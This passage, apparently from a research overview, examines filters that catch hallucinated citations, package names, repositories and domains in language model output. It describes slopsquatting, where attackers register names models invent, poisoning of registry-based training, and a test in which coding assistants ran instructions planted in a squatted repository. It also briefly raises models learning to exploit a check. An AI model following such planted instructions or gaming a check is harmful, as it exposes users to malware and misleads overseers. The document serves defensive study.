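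New papers are especially likely to be wrongly flagged because databases can take weeks or months to add them. Language models that judge citations from memory have a similar problem. In *HALLMARK*, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of real papers from 2021–2023 and 75.9% of those from 2024–2025. Reminding the model that its knowledge has a cutoff date stopped these false flags, but it then answered "uncertain" for 94% of the newer citations and 53% of the older ones. Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged about 7% of both groups, possibly because it had seen the newer papers in training.

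Coverage also varies by language. OpenAlex has a far more balanced mix of languages than Web of Science, an older commercial database, according to *Evaluating the Linguistic Coverage of OpenAlex* (2024). But Zheng, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex*, found a large gap in its Chinese papers. From 2003 to 2011, OpenAlex got 60% to 70% of its papers from China through CNKI, the country's largest bibliographic database, but by 2016 that share was almost zero. The 50 journals with the steepest declines had 55,536 papers in OpenAlex for 2011 and 114 for 2016. A filter that relied on OpenAlex would accept many Chinese articles published in 2011 and reject similar ones published in the same journals in 2016.

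When a filter wrongly discards obscure references, it pushes the accepted ones further toward well-known work, which models already favor. Rao and colleagues describe a test in which three models suggested references for passages from 166 machine-learning papers. The real papers among the suggestions had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited.

### How long outputs multiply the loss

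False rejections do much more harm when a filter discards whole outputs. Even *HALLMARK*'s most lenient rule, which rejects 4.9% of real citations, would discard nearly two thirds of outputs with 20 real references if its errors were independent.

The loss is greatest for outputs that cite poorly indexed work. Suppose, for illustration, that a check wrongly rejects 1% of well-indexed references and 30% of non-English ones. An answer with 20 well-indexed references passes 82% of the time. If five of the 20 are non-English, it passes only 14% of the time. If the model writes both kinds of answer equally often, 85% of the accepted answers will cite no non-English work, even if every reference is correct.

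Discarding only the failed reference would keep most of each answer, but the filter would still discard 30% of the non-English references. When the registry is incomplete, the filter should treat a missing record as "unknown" and check other sources before rejecting the reference.

### Choosing a threshold

The best threshold depends on the costs of the two errors and of another draw. Let A be the cost of accepting a bad reference, R the cost of losing a good one, and D the cost of drawing again. If a reference has a probability q of being bad, accepting it costs qA on average, and rejecting it costs D + (1 − q)R. Rejecting is cheaper when

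q > (R + D)/(A + R)

If A is 100, R is 5 and D is 1, the filter should reject any reference with more than a 5.7% chance of being bad. If A is 20, the threshold rises to 24%. This rule assumes that the replacement will be good. If replacements are often bad, the threshold should be higher.

The system can also send a reference to a human reviewer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose a review costs 2 and always gives the right verdict, and the system draws another reference whenever the reviewer finds one bad. With A at 100, the lowest-cost policy is to accept references with less than about a 2% chance of being bad, reject those above 67%, and send the rest to the reviewer.

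Many checks give only a yes or no, so the choice is between rules. This table applies the *HALLMARK* rates to 1,000 citations, of which 20 are bad, and again sets R to 5 and D to 1. The last three columns show the total cost for different values of A.

| Reject if missing from | Bad citations accepted | Good citations rejected | A = 20 | A = 100 | A = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 20 | 0 | 400 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
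| All three databases | 15 | 48 | 593 | 1,791 | 7,783 |
| At least two | 12 | 197 | 1,423 | 2,356 | 7,020 |
| Any database | 3 | 714 | 4,369 | 4,633 | 5,953 |

When a bad citation costs only 20, using no filter has the lowest cost. At 100, the best rule is to reject citations missing from all three databases. Rejecting those missing from at least two is best only between about 270 and 370, and at 500 the best rule is to reject those missing from even one.

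The table understates how much redrawing the strictest rule requires, because it counts only one redraw per rejection. That rule rejects 73% of citations, so getting one accepted would take almost four draws on average. The table probably also understates how well the most lenient rule catches wholly invented papers, because it counts altered versions of real papers among the bad citations.

The harm done by a wrong verdict depends on what happens after a rejection. A coding assistant can generate another package name in seconds, but flagging a citation in a published paper amounts to accusing its authors. *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), an audit of conference papers, therefore gave authors the benefit of the doubt. It called a citation hallucinated only if a manual search found no matching paper, or found a similar one that differed in at least two key details.

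The effect of a wrong verdict also depends on how many tries remain. Iyengar studied agents that fix software issues, with a language model scoring each fix. When the agent had only one try, rejecting fixes that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent could not replace a correct fix that was rejected. The best policy used no filter with one try, a lenient threshold with two, and a stricter one with four or more. But that comparison scored a wrong fix the same as no fix. If a wrong fix is worse than no fix, a filter can be worthwhile even with one try.

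A threshold can also become outdated when the developer changes the model. Iyengar compared wrong math answers from a large and a small Llama model, using 19 *reward models*, which score the quality of answers. With a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted more of the large model's wrong answers than of the small model's. After Iyengar reset the thresholds so that 90% of each model's right answers passed, nine did. An existence check has no threshold to reset, so when a new model produces more references that exist but are wrong, the developer has to add a check that references fit.

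## Attackers who register the invented names

An existence check catches an invented package name only while the name is unregistered, and anyone can register it. *Slopsquatting* means registering a package under a name that language models are known to invent, usually to spread malware. Hillah and colleagues credit the term to Seth Larson, a security engineer at the Python Software Foundation. Once the package is registered, the lookup finds it and the filter accepts the name.

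The attack has four steps:

1. An attacker finds a name that models often invent and registers a malicious package under it.
2. A developer asks a model for code, and the model writes that name.
3. The filter looks up the name, finds it in the registry and accepts the output.
4. The package manager installs the package, whose code can run during installation or when the program starts.

The attacker never has to contact the developer or the company that made the model. According to Churilov, anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm for free, and neither registry reviews first uploads. Finding the invented names is also cheap, since Churilov's 199,840 outputs cost about $1,160. Registries and security teams could therefore afford to look for them first.

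A filter can increase the share of answers that contain the attacker's package. In a hypothetical example, a model responds to a prompt by recommending the right package 60% of the time and each of eight invented names 5% of the time. An attacker registers one of the eight. Without a filter, 5% of answers contain the malicious package, and the other seven names fail to install. A filter discards answers with those seven names and redraws, so the malicious package appears in 5/65, or 7.7%, of the accepted answers.

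A filter that uses an old copy of the registry would reject any malicious package registered since, along with every new legitimate one.

### Do invented names get registered?

In June and July 2025, somebody used more than 250 new accounts to publish 1,525 projects on PyPI. According to PyPI's *Prohibiting inbox.ru email domain registrations* (2025), the registry found out on July 8, when a user reported that Claude Sonnet 4 had recommended a project that did not exist. PyPI removed all the projects, disabled the accounts and blocked their email provider.

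The projects contained no code, but PyPI suspects that they were a rehearsal for an attack. The names may not have come from a model. PyPI thinks they may have been the commands that start popular programs, which often differ from the programs' package names. Someone could have collected those commands from documentation.

The best evidence on how often invented names get registered comes from a list that Churilov published by mistake on April 30, 2026. It contained the names that all five tested models had invented, and it stayed public until November 7. Churilov then compared the published names with unpublished ones, using a plan written before checking any registry.

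Of the 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered packages about six months later. The rate was about the same for published names (1 of 104) and unpublished ones (24 of 2,178). The main test compared published names with names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matched by frequency and length. None of the 87 published names in that comparison were registered, compared with two of the 101 others.

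This is weak evidence that publishing such lists is harmless. The study had an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if publication raised the registration rate from 1% to about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval excludes an increase of more than 2.5 percentage points, but a smaller increase could matter. Even if publication had doubled the rate to 2%, there was about a 17% chance that none of the 87 names would be registered. The list may also have had few readers. One archived copy had 20 downloads, and one person made a public copy of the repository.

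The study also contains little information about why people registered the names. One of the 25 packages contained malware, and npm removed it. Two were empty, including one whose publisher described it as a name reservation. The other 22 contained files that Churilov did not inspect.

Some of these registrations are probably coincidences, since models invent the kind of plausible names that developers choose for real projects. Larson (2026), in *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)*, reports more than 900 new PyPI projects a day, or roughly 170,000 over the period of the study. To measure the models' influence, a study would need a comparison group of equally plausible names that no model had invented.

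Churilov also found that at least 23 of the names the models suggested had previously hosted malware. Thirteen were on npm, which had replaced the malware with placeholder packages, and ten were on PyPI, which had deleted the packages. Models can therefore still recommend a name after the registry has removed its malware.

### A second check on the package's metadata

If a lookup cannot distinguish a malicious package from a legitimate one, a filter can also examine the package's record. *Names Can Hurt* (Raj and Sahu, August 2026) tests a two-layer detector that does this on local coding models. The first layer looks up each name on PyPI. If the package exists, a classifier evaluates it on ten features, such as the length of the name, its similarity to popular packages, the number of maintainers and whether the record links to GitHub.

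The detector also has a table of import names, but it checks the table only if the lookup finds nothing. If it checked the table first, a malicious package registered under a well-known import name could pass as the real library.

Across 385 runs, the detector flagged 179 of 823 package mentions. Of those 179, 89 named packages that did not exist on PyPI, and the other 90 named registered packages.

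Raj and Sahu describe these packages as squats or low-quality lookalikes but did not check whether any were malicious. Of the 90 flags, 46 were for `pil` and `faiss`, which are import names of well-known libraries, so the flags are not evidence of 90 attacks.

The researchers also ran the detector on 300 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, allowing one retry per prompt. Both tries failed on 0% to 10% of prompts in the five most routine categories and on 40% to 73% in the six worst. Many of the harder prompts were bait that named made-up packages or asked for something like the newest and most capable library for a task. The researchers call these figures hallucination rates, but they exclude prompts that passed on the second try and include any false alarms by the detector.

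When both tries failed, the system switched to a larger Llama model, which produced an accepted answer in only 14 of 85 cases. The two models often invented the same names, so a model from another developer might have done better.

The classifier's good test results may not last once attackers adapt. A one-line rule that flagged any package with no listed maintainer or no GitHub link performed as well as the classifier. Attackers can easily add a GitHub link, and the researchers did not test packages with convincing metadata. The classifier also tends to flag new legitimate packages for months, because they have short records and unfamiliar names.

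### Training a model on the registry's verdicts

A developer can also use the registry to train a model to invent fewer names. Spracklen, Koushanfar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Ghostbusters*, call their method *adaptive unlearning*. It repeats four steps:

1. The model writes code for a set of prompts and lists the packages involved.
2. A program looks up each package in a saved copy of the PyPI index.
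3. Training makes the names that exist more probable and the missing names less probable.
4. When a prompt stops producing invented names, or after five rounds, the model rewords it so that training doesn't just fix one particular wording.

The training loss has a separate term for each kind of token:

L = 1.00 × L(existing names) + 1.25 × L(missing names) + 1.00 × L(all other text)

The first term falls as the model gives existing names more probability, and the second falls as it gives missing names less. The third keeps the rest of the output close to what the model wrote before. Without it, the model got much worse at coding and sometimes kept generating text indefinitely.

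The researchers tested two DeepSeek coding models. The coding score is the average of four standard benchmarks.

| Model | Invented names before | Invented names after | Coding score before | Coding score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 21.2% | 2.6% | 67.0 | 68.6 |
| 16 billion parameters | 27.8% | 6.1% | 77.4 | 73.2 |

These are large reductions, although the bigger model lost some coding ability. The test was also fairly easy, because the researchers trained on 20 prompts chosen for producing invented names and tested on 40 rewordings of them. The results show that the method works on new wordings of a task, but not whether it works on new tasks.

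Slopsquatting can reverse the training signal. If an attacker registers an invented name before the developer copies the index, the lookup in step 2 returns "exists", and step 3 makes the model more likely to produce that name. Spracklen and colleagues call this *oracle poisoning* and warn that nothing in the process would reveal it. They recommend checking the copy of the index for such registrations before training, but do not measure how much damage a poisoned copy would do.

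Churilov's registration rate of about 1% suggests that few names would be poisoned by chance. But a deliberate attacker would choose the names that models invent most often, which the training would also encounter most. The damage could outlast the malicious package, because deleting it from PyPI does not change the model.

### Invented repositories and web domains

Attackers can do the same with anything people can register under a name they choose. On GitHub, a repository's address consists of the owner's name and the repository's name. Users often ask a coding assistant to download a project by the repository's name alone, so the model has to supply the owner's name.

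In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the command to download each of 15 popular repositories, 100 times per model. The models gave the wrong owner 92.4% of the time for ten repositories created in 2025 and 0.9% of the time for five created between 2013 and 2018, probably because the newer projects were missing from the training data. In 27% of the answers about new repositories, nobody had registered the owner name the model gave, so an attacker could have claimed it.

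To test the danger, the researchers registered one such name and put test instructions in a repository under it. They then asked six coding assistants to download the project. The assistants carried out the instructions in 20% to 65% of trials, depending on the assistant and the type of instructions.

Searching the web first prevented most of the errors. In tests with three models in one coding assistant, 93.4% of the addresses were correct when the assistant searched and 0.9% when it did not. The assistant chose when to search, and skipped it in 32% of these runs, so this was not a controlled experiment, but a model has little chance of guessing an owner it has never seen. Developers could require a search, or users could give the full address.

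Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied web domains in *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026. The group gave two small commercial models 685,339 prompts about 913 brands and collected 2.1 million web addresses, about 37% of which did not resolve. The group designed the prompts to provoke invented addresses, so the rate is probably lower in ordinary use.

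The report's main figure, about 250,000 unregistered domains, is hard to reconcile with its other numbers. It classifies only about 87,630 of the failed addresses (10.8%) as having an unregistered domain, which is too few to include 250,000 different domains. The other failed addresses had an invented page or subdomain under a domain that somebody already owned.

Unit 42 then watched for new registrations and reported several domains that attackers registered weeks after the models had produced them. One attacker registered a domain 23 days later and used it to imitate a postal service's online shop. Files on the server showed that the attacker had built the fake shop with an AI coding assistant.

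Unit 42 takes this as evidence that the attacker and the researchers got the domain from the same pattern in language models. But the files show only that a model helped write the code, not that it suggested the domain. In another case, an attacker registered a fake banking domain 11 months before the researchers' models produced it. Adding a word such as "login" or "business" to a brand name is an obvious idea for people too. The report does not compare the invented domains with other plausible ones, so it cannot show that models influenced the attackers' choices.

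A malicious address is equally dangerous to users wherever the attacker got the idea for it. Other security systems had already flagged 13,229 of the models' addresses as malicious. Many would presumably pass a check that tests only whether a link works.

### Defences beyond existence

A package that appeared last week and has no users deserves more suspicion than one with years of releases. But an attacker can build up a harmless release and download history before adding malicious code. *ConfuGuard* (2025), which describes a detector that has found 630 confirmed attacks, distinguishes packages that are malicious in their first version from those that become malicious in a later update.

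Download counts can also mislead, because people who follow a model's advice add to them. The security company Aikido reports that a confirmed malicious npm package was still getting 233 downloads a week in February 2026. Its name fits the pattern of slopsquatting, though Aikido says it cannot prove what the attackers intended.

A company can keep an approved list and allow only packages that somebody has reviewed. This is probably the strongest defence against slopsquatting, because registering a name does not put it on the list. The list takes work to maintain, and it does not help if an attacker takes over an approved package. When attackers compromised LiteLLM, a popular library for using language models, people downloaded the malicious versions 119,000 times before PyPI quarantined them, according to Larson.

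The list should also record which registry each package comes from, because many package managers identify packages by name alone (SLSA, 2024). In a *dependency confusion* attack, somebody registers the name of a company's internal package on a public registry, and the package manager may install the public package instead. Nesbitt (2025) warns that dependency confusion and slopsquatting could combine into a worse attack than either alone.

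Pinning a package means specifying the exact version to install, so that a malicious update does not arrive automatically. Between 40% and 50% of the LiteLLM installations were unpinned. Pinning offers no protection the first time a developer installs a slopsquatted package, and afterwards it keeps the malicious version in place. Because a release can contain several files, an attacker could also add a malicious file to a version that developers have already pinned. PyPI reduced this risk in 2026 by rejecting new files for releases more than 14 days old.

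Some developers install new versions only after they have been public for a few days, a practice Willison (2026) calls a dependency cooldown. The delay gives other people time to find malware. Developers can apply the same rule to new packages, but it helps only if somebody examines them during the delay. A slopsquatted package may attract no attention until a model recommends it, and by then the delay may be over. In the 2025 incident on PyPI, the first projects appeared 12 days before a user reported the problem, so a delay of a few days would not have been enough. Longer delays hold back urgent security fixes unless the developer makes exceptions.

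A registry can block a name so that nobody can use it. PyPI rejects names that are too similar to an existing project's or that its administrators have prohibited, according to its help page, which is quoted in a discussion of *PEP 752*, a proposal for reserved name prefixes. These rules help with near misses, which make up more than half of Churilov's 104 shared names, but less with names that don't resemble any existing project's. PyPI told Churilov that 41 names from an earlier version of the shared list were still open to registration.

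Blocking every invented name would be difficult, since the 2024 study of 16 models found 205,474 of them. Blocking only the names that several models produce is more practical and would protect the most users.

Some defenders register the names that models are likely to invent themselves. In *Slopsquatting for the common good*, a thread on a Python forum, one developer described doing this with a friend, and another replied that PyPI's administrators could prohibit the names instead. Prohibition also works better with a filter, because a lookup for a prohibited name still returns "absent" and the filter rejects it, whereas a defender's empty package makes the lookup return "exists".

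## Whether filtering hides systematic errors

A model that confuses import names with package names might recommend `google-protobuf` or `pil`. Both names come from the same mistake, but the filter rejects `google-protobuf` and accepts `pil` because it checks only whether somebody has registered the name.

A filter can remove all hallucinated references without fixing what caused them. To test whether the same cause also produces errors the filter misses, a developer can check the accepted references by hand and compare their error rate between prompts that had many rejections and prompts that had few. If the rejected references were random slips, the two rates should be about equal. If the rate is higher where rejections are common, the rejected references and the errors among accepted ones probably share a cause.

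### Two generators behind the same filter

Generator A below is the model from the earlier example of a perfect existence check, and generator B is a less accurate model. All the numbers are made up. As before, the filter redraws each nonexistent reference until it gets one that exists.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 80% | 60% |
| Existing but wrong | 15% | 20% |
| Nonexistent | 5% | 20% |
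| Nonexistent after filtering | 0% | 0% |
| Existing but wrong after filtering | 15.8% | 25% |
| Average draws per accepted reference | 1.05 | 1.25 |

The filter doesn't change the ratio of right to wrong references, which stays at 16 to 3 for A and 3 to 1 for B. B's accepted references are wrong more often, but checking that they exist won't reveal this, because all the accepted references from both generators exist. The difference between the generators is visible only in the rejections, which are four times as common for B.

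However, a low rejection rate doesn't guarantee that the accepted references are correct. If 60% of a third generator's references were correct, 38% existed but were wrong and 2% didn't exist, it would have the fewest rejections of the three, yet 39% of its accepted references would be wrong. Rejections are a useful warning only if real models that produce more nonexistent references also tend to produce more that exist but are wrong.

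### An audit of 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, the largest study relevant to this question, Zhao, Wang and colleagues searched four collections of scientific papers for nonexistent citations. Three of the collections contain preprints, and the fourth, PubMed Central, contains published journal articles. The last two columns are estimates for August 2025.

| Collection | Papers | References | Share hallucinated | Number that month |
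|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The audit works like this:

1. A program extracts the references and picks out each title. For arXiv, it reads the bibliography files of the 60.9% of papers written in LaTeX, and the PDFs of the rest.
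2. It searches for each title in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and accepts any sufficiently similar match.
3. GPT-4o-mini removes references to non-academic sources. The program then extracts the remaining titles again and repeats the search.
4. A Google Scholar search accepts a title if it finds a clear match, or if several papers cite a work with that title.
5. The researchers compare the share still unmatched with the share from before language models came into wide use.

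Many unmatched references are real. *Testing Our Foundations* checked 464 suspect references by hand and confirmed only 30 as hallucinated. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimate how many references are hallucinated without labeling individual ones. The share of unmatched references was fairly stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply, and they count only the excess over the earlier level as hallucinated.

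The estimate assumes that ordinary matching errors have not become more common since 2022. If authors now cite more sources that the databases lack, the estimate is too high. However, the method also lowers the estimate because it ignores real titles with invented details, and its Google Scholar step accepts an invented title once several papers have copied it.

The estimate of 146,932 hallucinated citations in 2025 also assumes the trend up to August continued for the rest of the year. PubMed Central contributed almost two thirds of the August total, apparently scaled up from the 10% sample, so the estimate depends heavily on that collection. The upward trend is more certain. Badalova and Mayr report that the audit in *The Lancet* found a fabricated reference in one of every 2,828 papers in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

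Existing safeguards caught few of these citations. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected, and estimated that 78.8% of the nonexistent citations in submissions passed moderation. They also checked the published versions of 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references, and found that 85.3% of the hallucinated citations remained. The second figure may be too high if it includes real references that the databases lack, since authors have no reason to remove those. If a third of the references were real and all of those remained, about 78% of the invented ones would have remained.

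Neither figure measures how well an existence check works, because moderators and peer reviewers do not systematically look up every reference. The rate of hallucinated citations in rejected manuscripts had reached 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted papers. Moderators had mostly rejected these manuscripts for other reasons, so invented citations seem to occur alongside other problems and may share causes with them.

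### The real references in the same papers

Most affected papers contain only a few invented citations. On arXiv, the share of papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share with at least half unmatched rose by 0.1 points. Zhao and colleagues suggest that authors accept a mixture of real and invented references from a model without checking them all. If so, the affected papers also contain many real references that a model chose, and an existence check would leave those in place.

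The invented citations skew toward prominent researchers. Real authors whose names appeared on them had on average 68.8% more publications and 58.3% more citations than authors named in comparable real references. Zhao and colleagues then compared only the valid references in affected papers with reference lists of the same length from other papers in the same month and subfield. They found that the valid references also skewed toward prominent authors.

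This finding matters most for the question of hidden errors, because an existence check would remove the invented citations from these papers but leave the same lean in the remaining references. However, Zhao and colleagues call the support only suggestive and do not quantify it in the text, and other explanations are possible.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that the authors differ in experience. Senior authors on affected papers had published 27% to 73% fewer papers before 2023 than those on comparison papers, depending on the collection. Someone new to a field may cite mostly famous work because they know little else, whether or not they use a model. The comparison of valid references matched papers on date, field and length, but not on the authors' experience.

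In *Citing Less Critically*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by having models and people fill the same gaps. They took 1,746 papers from three 2025 conferences on language processing and removed the sentences that contained citations. They gave six models the sentences on either side, the section heading, the paper's title and the number of works to cite, and had them write replacements with references. The papers were newer than the models' training data, so the models could not have memorized the original sentences.

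The researchers looked up every reference in Dimensions, a bibliographic database, and dropped those with no match, so their results describe only references that passed an existence filter. The papers the models chose typically had 1.3 to 4.5 times as many citations as those the human authors chose for the same type of citation. The gap was much smaller for citations that criticized or contrasted with earlier work, and for these, two models chose less-cited papers than people did.

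The filter could have caused some of this lean. Niimi found that GPT-4.1 reproduces highly cited papers more accurately, so a lookup that requires a close match will discard more of the obscure ones. If filtering caused the lean, it should be strongest in the models that lose the most references, but DeepSeek-V3.2 had both the highest match rate in the experiment (81.9%) and the largest citation ratio (4.45).

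Naser's audit of ten models shows a similar pattern. GPT-5-mini had the lowest hallucination rate, and its confirmed references had a median of 1,036 citations. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest rate and a median of 362. The typical paper in the fields tested has 50 to 100 citations. The models differ in many other ways, but this suggests that the lean toward highly cited papers comes mainly from which papers the models cite and less from which references the filter discards.

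The strongest evidence against the inference comes from *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025) by Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, four of whom also worked on the audit of 111 million references. They compared researchers' citations before and after they began to use language models, with non-users as a control group. After adoption, the cited works were on average 0.38 years younger and had about 2% fewer citations. Comparing the same people over time controls for lasting differences in experience better than comparing different papers does.

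The two results may be compatible. Kusumegi and colleagues identified users from the wording of abstracts, so their group includes many people who had a model polish their English but chose their own references. Their data also end in June 2024, just as hallucinated citations began to rise most steeply. The experiment by Liu and colleagues makes it fairly clear that models prefer well-known papers when they choose the references themselves, and that checking whether the references exist doesn't remove this preference. It is still uncertain how much models contribute to the same preference in published papers.

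Preferring famous papers is also not always an error, because a famous paper may be the best source. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) points out that correlational studies cannot separate an author's authority from the content of the paper. Its experiment supplies the candidate papers in the prompt and varies only the signs of authority, so any change in the recommendation must come from those signs.

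Liu and colleagues also found that the models often failed to preserve criticism, which is harder to defend. When the human authors had cited a work critically, the models' replacement sentence was critical only 35% to 51% of the time, and 12% to 31% of the replacements endorsed the work instead. A language model classified the sentences, but three human annotators saw the same trend. Letting GPT-5.1 search the web barely changed this result, so although search can help a model find papers that exist, it evidently doesn't fix how the model uses them.

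### What rejected outputs have in common

Rejected outputs can reveal what is wrong with a model. In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim, Berg-Kirkpatrick and D'Antoni (2026) present PALLA, a method that learns from these outputs. It produces *prefix filters*, short programs that read an unfinished output and detect a mistake the model often makes.

1. The model writes 50 to 500 outputs without any filter.
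2. A checker, such as a compiler, separates the valid outputs from the invalid ones.
3. PALLA groups the invalid outputs by the error that the checker reports.
4. A larger model, GPT-5.4-mini, reads each group along with some valid outputs and writes prefix filters for the errors it finds.
5. PALLA tests each filter and keeps it only if it catches invalid outputs and wrongly rejects at most 1% of valid ones. If a filter fails, the larger model gets the reason and tries again.
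6. The small model writes new outputs with the filters on, and PALLA learns from the remaining errors. The researchers ran three rounds.

The system stops generating as soon as a prefix filter detects an error, then restarts with CARS, the sampling method that keeps a record of failed beginnings.

Qwen2.5-7B often called hallucinated operators when writing code in MLIR, a language used inside compilers. For example, it called `torch.aten.softmax`, which MLIR's PyTorch library does not define. One filter looked for just three such names and accounted for about a third of the errors caught for that model.

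The table averages results for five small models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. Each figure is a share of the bad outputs the models produced without filters. For molecules, "bad" includes valid molecules that would make poor drugs.

| Task | Caught by the model's own filters | Caught by its three most active filters | Caught by another model's filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR code | 69% | 35% | 24% |
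| Molecules | 57% | 40% | 14% |
| Database queries | 36% | 25% | 23% |
| Summaries without private data | 83% | 46% | 68% |
| TypeScript code | 69% | 37% | 65% |

Three filters typically caught half or more of what the full set caught, so a few recurring mistakes account for many of the errors. For MLIR and molecules, filters learned from one model caught few of another model's errors. Even within the Qwen family, filters learned from the 14-billion-parameter model caught only 12% of the bad MLIR code from the 7-billion-parameter model. These errors are more specific to each model than the invented package names that several models share.

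Filters for summaries transferred well because all the models made the same main mistake, revealing people's names. The TypeScript figure is misleading because one filter learned for Qwen2.5-1.5B rejects any output that begins with blank space, after which that model almost never produces working code. Applied to Gemma 3 12B, the filter rejected every invalid program but also many valid ones.

Removing one kind of error can expose another. Without filters, 260 of 500 TypeScript programs from Qwen2.5-1.5B failed with a particular syntax error. The first round of filters cut this to seven, but the number of programs that failed because the compiler could not find a name rose from 23 to 51. This may be partly because Kim and colleagues classified each program by its first error, so syntax errors had probably hidden some undefined names. For Llama 3.1 8B, later rounds only replaced some errors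 with others, and the share of programs that compiled stopped rising, though it was still well above the unfiltered rate.

Code that compiles can still be wrong, so TypeScript is a good test of whether accepted outputs are better in other respects. With filtering, the share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's programs that compiled rose from 16% to 70%, and the number of tasks it solved within ten tries rose from 13 or 16 (the paper gives both numbers) to 29 of 50. No other model solved more than two additional tasks, although the compile rate rose substantially for most of them. For those models, the filters removed visible errors but left most of the failures to solve the task.

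Prefix filters can also block a real name that begins with a hallucinated one. Llama 3.1 8B often queried a database for the column `results.status`, which does not exist, though `results.statusId` does. A filter that rejected `results.status` as soon as it appeared would block `results.statusId` too. A lookup avoids this by waiting until the name is complete.

### When rejected outputs are only noise

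Skinnider's molecule experiments support a more favorable view of filtering. Most of the invalid strings were improbable, and discarding them left a better set. The invented citations in Naser's audit also behaved somewhat like noise, since they tended to change between runs.

But a model's errors can still be systematic if the titles it invents vary while the topics on which it invents them stay the same. All ten models in Naser's audit hallucinated more when the prompt asked for recent papers (74.1% overall) than when it asked for foundational ones (55.0%). The rate was also lower for AI and language processing (26.6%) than for structural engineering (50.1%). Naser's strict threshold counts many garbled references to real papers as hallucinations, but these figures suggest that the models have learned the literature of some areas much less well than others.

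A filter discards more references from an answer to a structural engineer than from an answer about AI. The ones it accepts may still be worse, because a model that invents papers on a topic probably also knows less about what the real papers found. Naser didn't test whether the confirmed references were suitable, so this is a guess.

Discarding is most likely to help when the error is a slip that has little to do with the rest of the output, such as a missing bracket or the opening blank space that usually led Qwen2.5-1.5B to write an empty program. In these cases the model can do the task, and another draw often succeeds. This can hold even when the slip is very common, as the improvement in tasks solved by Qwen2.5-1.5B suggests. A cluster of similar errors therefore does not by itself show that accepted outputs are also faulty.

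Filtering is more likely to hide a problem when the model lacks the knowledge the task requires, has a general habit such as confusing import names with package names, or accepts a false premise from the user. In these cases, sampling again tends to produce the same invented name or a real but unsuitable one. Filtering hides the problem only if the check also tests for less than the user needs, as an existence check nearly always does.

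The most direct way to tell whether a filter is removing noise or hiding systematic errors is to compare outputs that passed on the first draw with outputs that passed after a rejection. If the second group is about as accurate, the rejected outputs were probably noise. If it is much less accurate, the filter is selecting valid names from the model's guesses.

### What filtered scores conceal

Filtering makes models look more alike. Without a filter, generator A is 80% accurate and generator B is 60% accurate, a gap of 20 percentage points. After filtering, the gap is about nine points (84.2% and 75%), and both would score 100% on whether their references exist. A buyer who sees only filtered scores would not know that B needs more draws, or how it would perform if the filter failed.

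Scoring outputs with the same check that filtered them is even worse. Stroebl and colleagues note that they could not have found the wrong solutions that passed the HumanEval tests if they had also used those tests to measure accuracy. They also found that these wrong solutions broke more style rules for variable names, comments and line length. Similarly, in the 2026 TypeScript results, the compile rate alone would have suggested large gains for models that solved almost no additional tasks.

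Sometimes researchers have a good reason to analyze only accepted outputs. Liu and colleagues could not count the citations of a paper that did not exist, so they dropped unmatched references. This removed 60.5% of the references from Claude 3.5 Haiku, 18.1% of those from DeepSeek-V3.2 and 13.3% of those from human authors. The human figure suggests that some of the dropped references were real. The researchers published the match rates and repeated the analysis on passages for which every model had a match, so readers can see how much the filter removed and whether it changed the results.

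Scores can also improve because the system returns no answer for hard prompts. If it answers 90 of 100 prompts and gets 72 right, its accuracy is 80% on the prompts it answered but 72% on all 100. Evaluations should report both numbers, along with the average number of draws.

### Training on accepted outputs

Developers often train models on outputs that passed a filter, which can make hidden errors permanent. If generator B learned to copy its accepted references perfectly, 75% of its references would be right, 25% would exist but be wrong, and none would be invented. Its total error rate would fall from 40% to 25%, but the share of references that exist but are wrong would rise from 20% to 25%.

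A second round of the same training would achieve nothing, because the filter would accept every output and the new training data would have the same errors as the old. The rejection rate would also have fallen to zero, so developers could no longer use it to detect B's weakness. A real model wouldn't copy its training data perfectly, but repeated training would move it closer to this outcome.

Stroebl and colleagues give a similar warning about reasoning models. Developers have a model try a problem many times and train on the solutions that pass a check. An imperfect check passes some wrong solutions, and Stroebl and colleagues expect this to limit how much the model can learn. A model may also learn to exploit the check's weaknesses. For example, a model rewarded only for naming packages that exist could learn to name a famous package whether or not it suits the task.

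Filtering also changes how much each prompt contributes to the training data. Suppose a developer draws 100 outputs for an easy prompt and 100 for a hard one, and the filter accepts 95 outputs for the easy prompt and 20 for the hard one. The hard prompt supplies only 17% of the accepted examples. Keeping the same number of accepted outputs per prompt would fix the imbalance, but it would not make the accepted answers to the hard prompt more accurate.

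Published papers create a slower version of the same problem. Zhao and colleagues report that language models often train on the same open-access papers that now contain hallucinated citations. They also found that Google Scholar lists a growing number of nonexistent works because other papers cite them. If a checker treats these entries as proof that a work exists, it will accept some of the errors that earlier models made. A checker should therefore require a record of the work itself, such as a publisher's page, not just a citation to it.

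### Keeping the errors visible

A system can show users only accepted outputs and still keep a record of the model's errors. For every draw, it should log the model version, the prompt, each reference and its verdict, the date of the registry copy, and how many draws came before. It should also record the prompts for which it stopped without accepting any draw.

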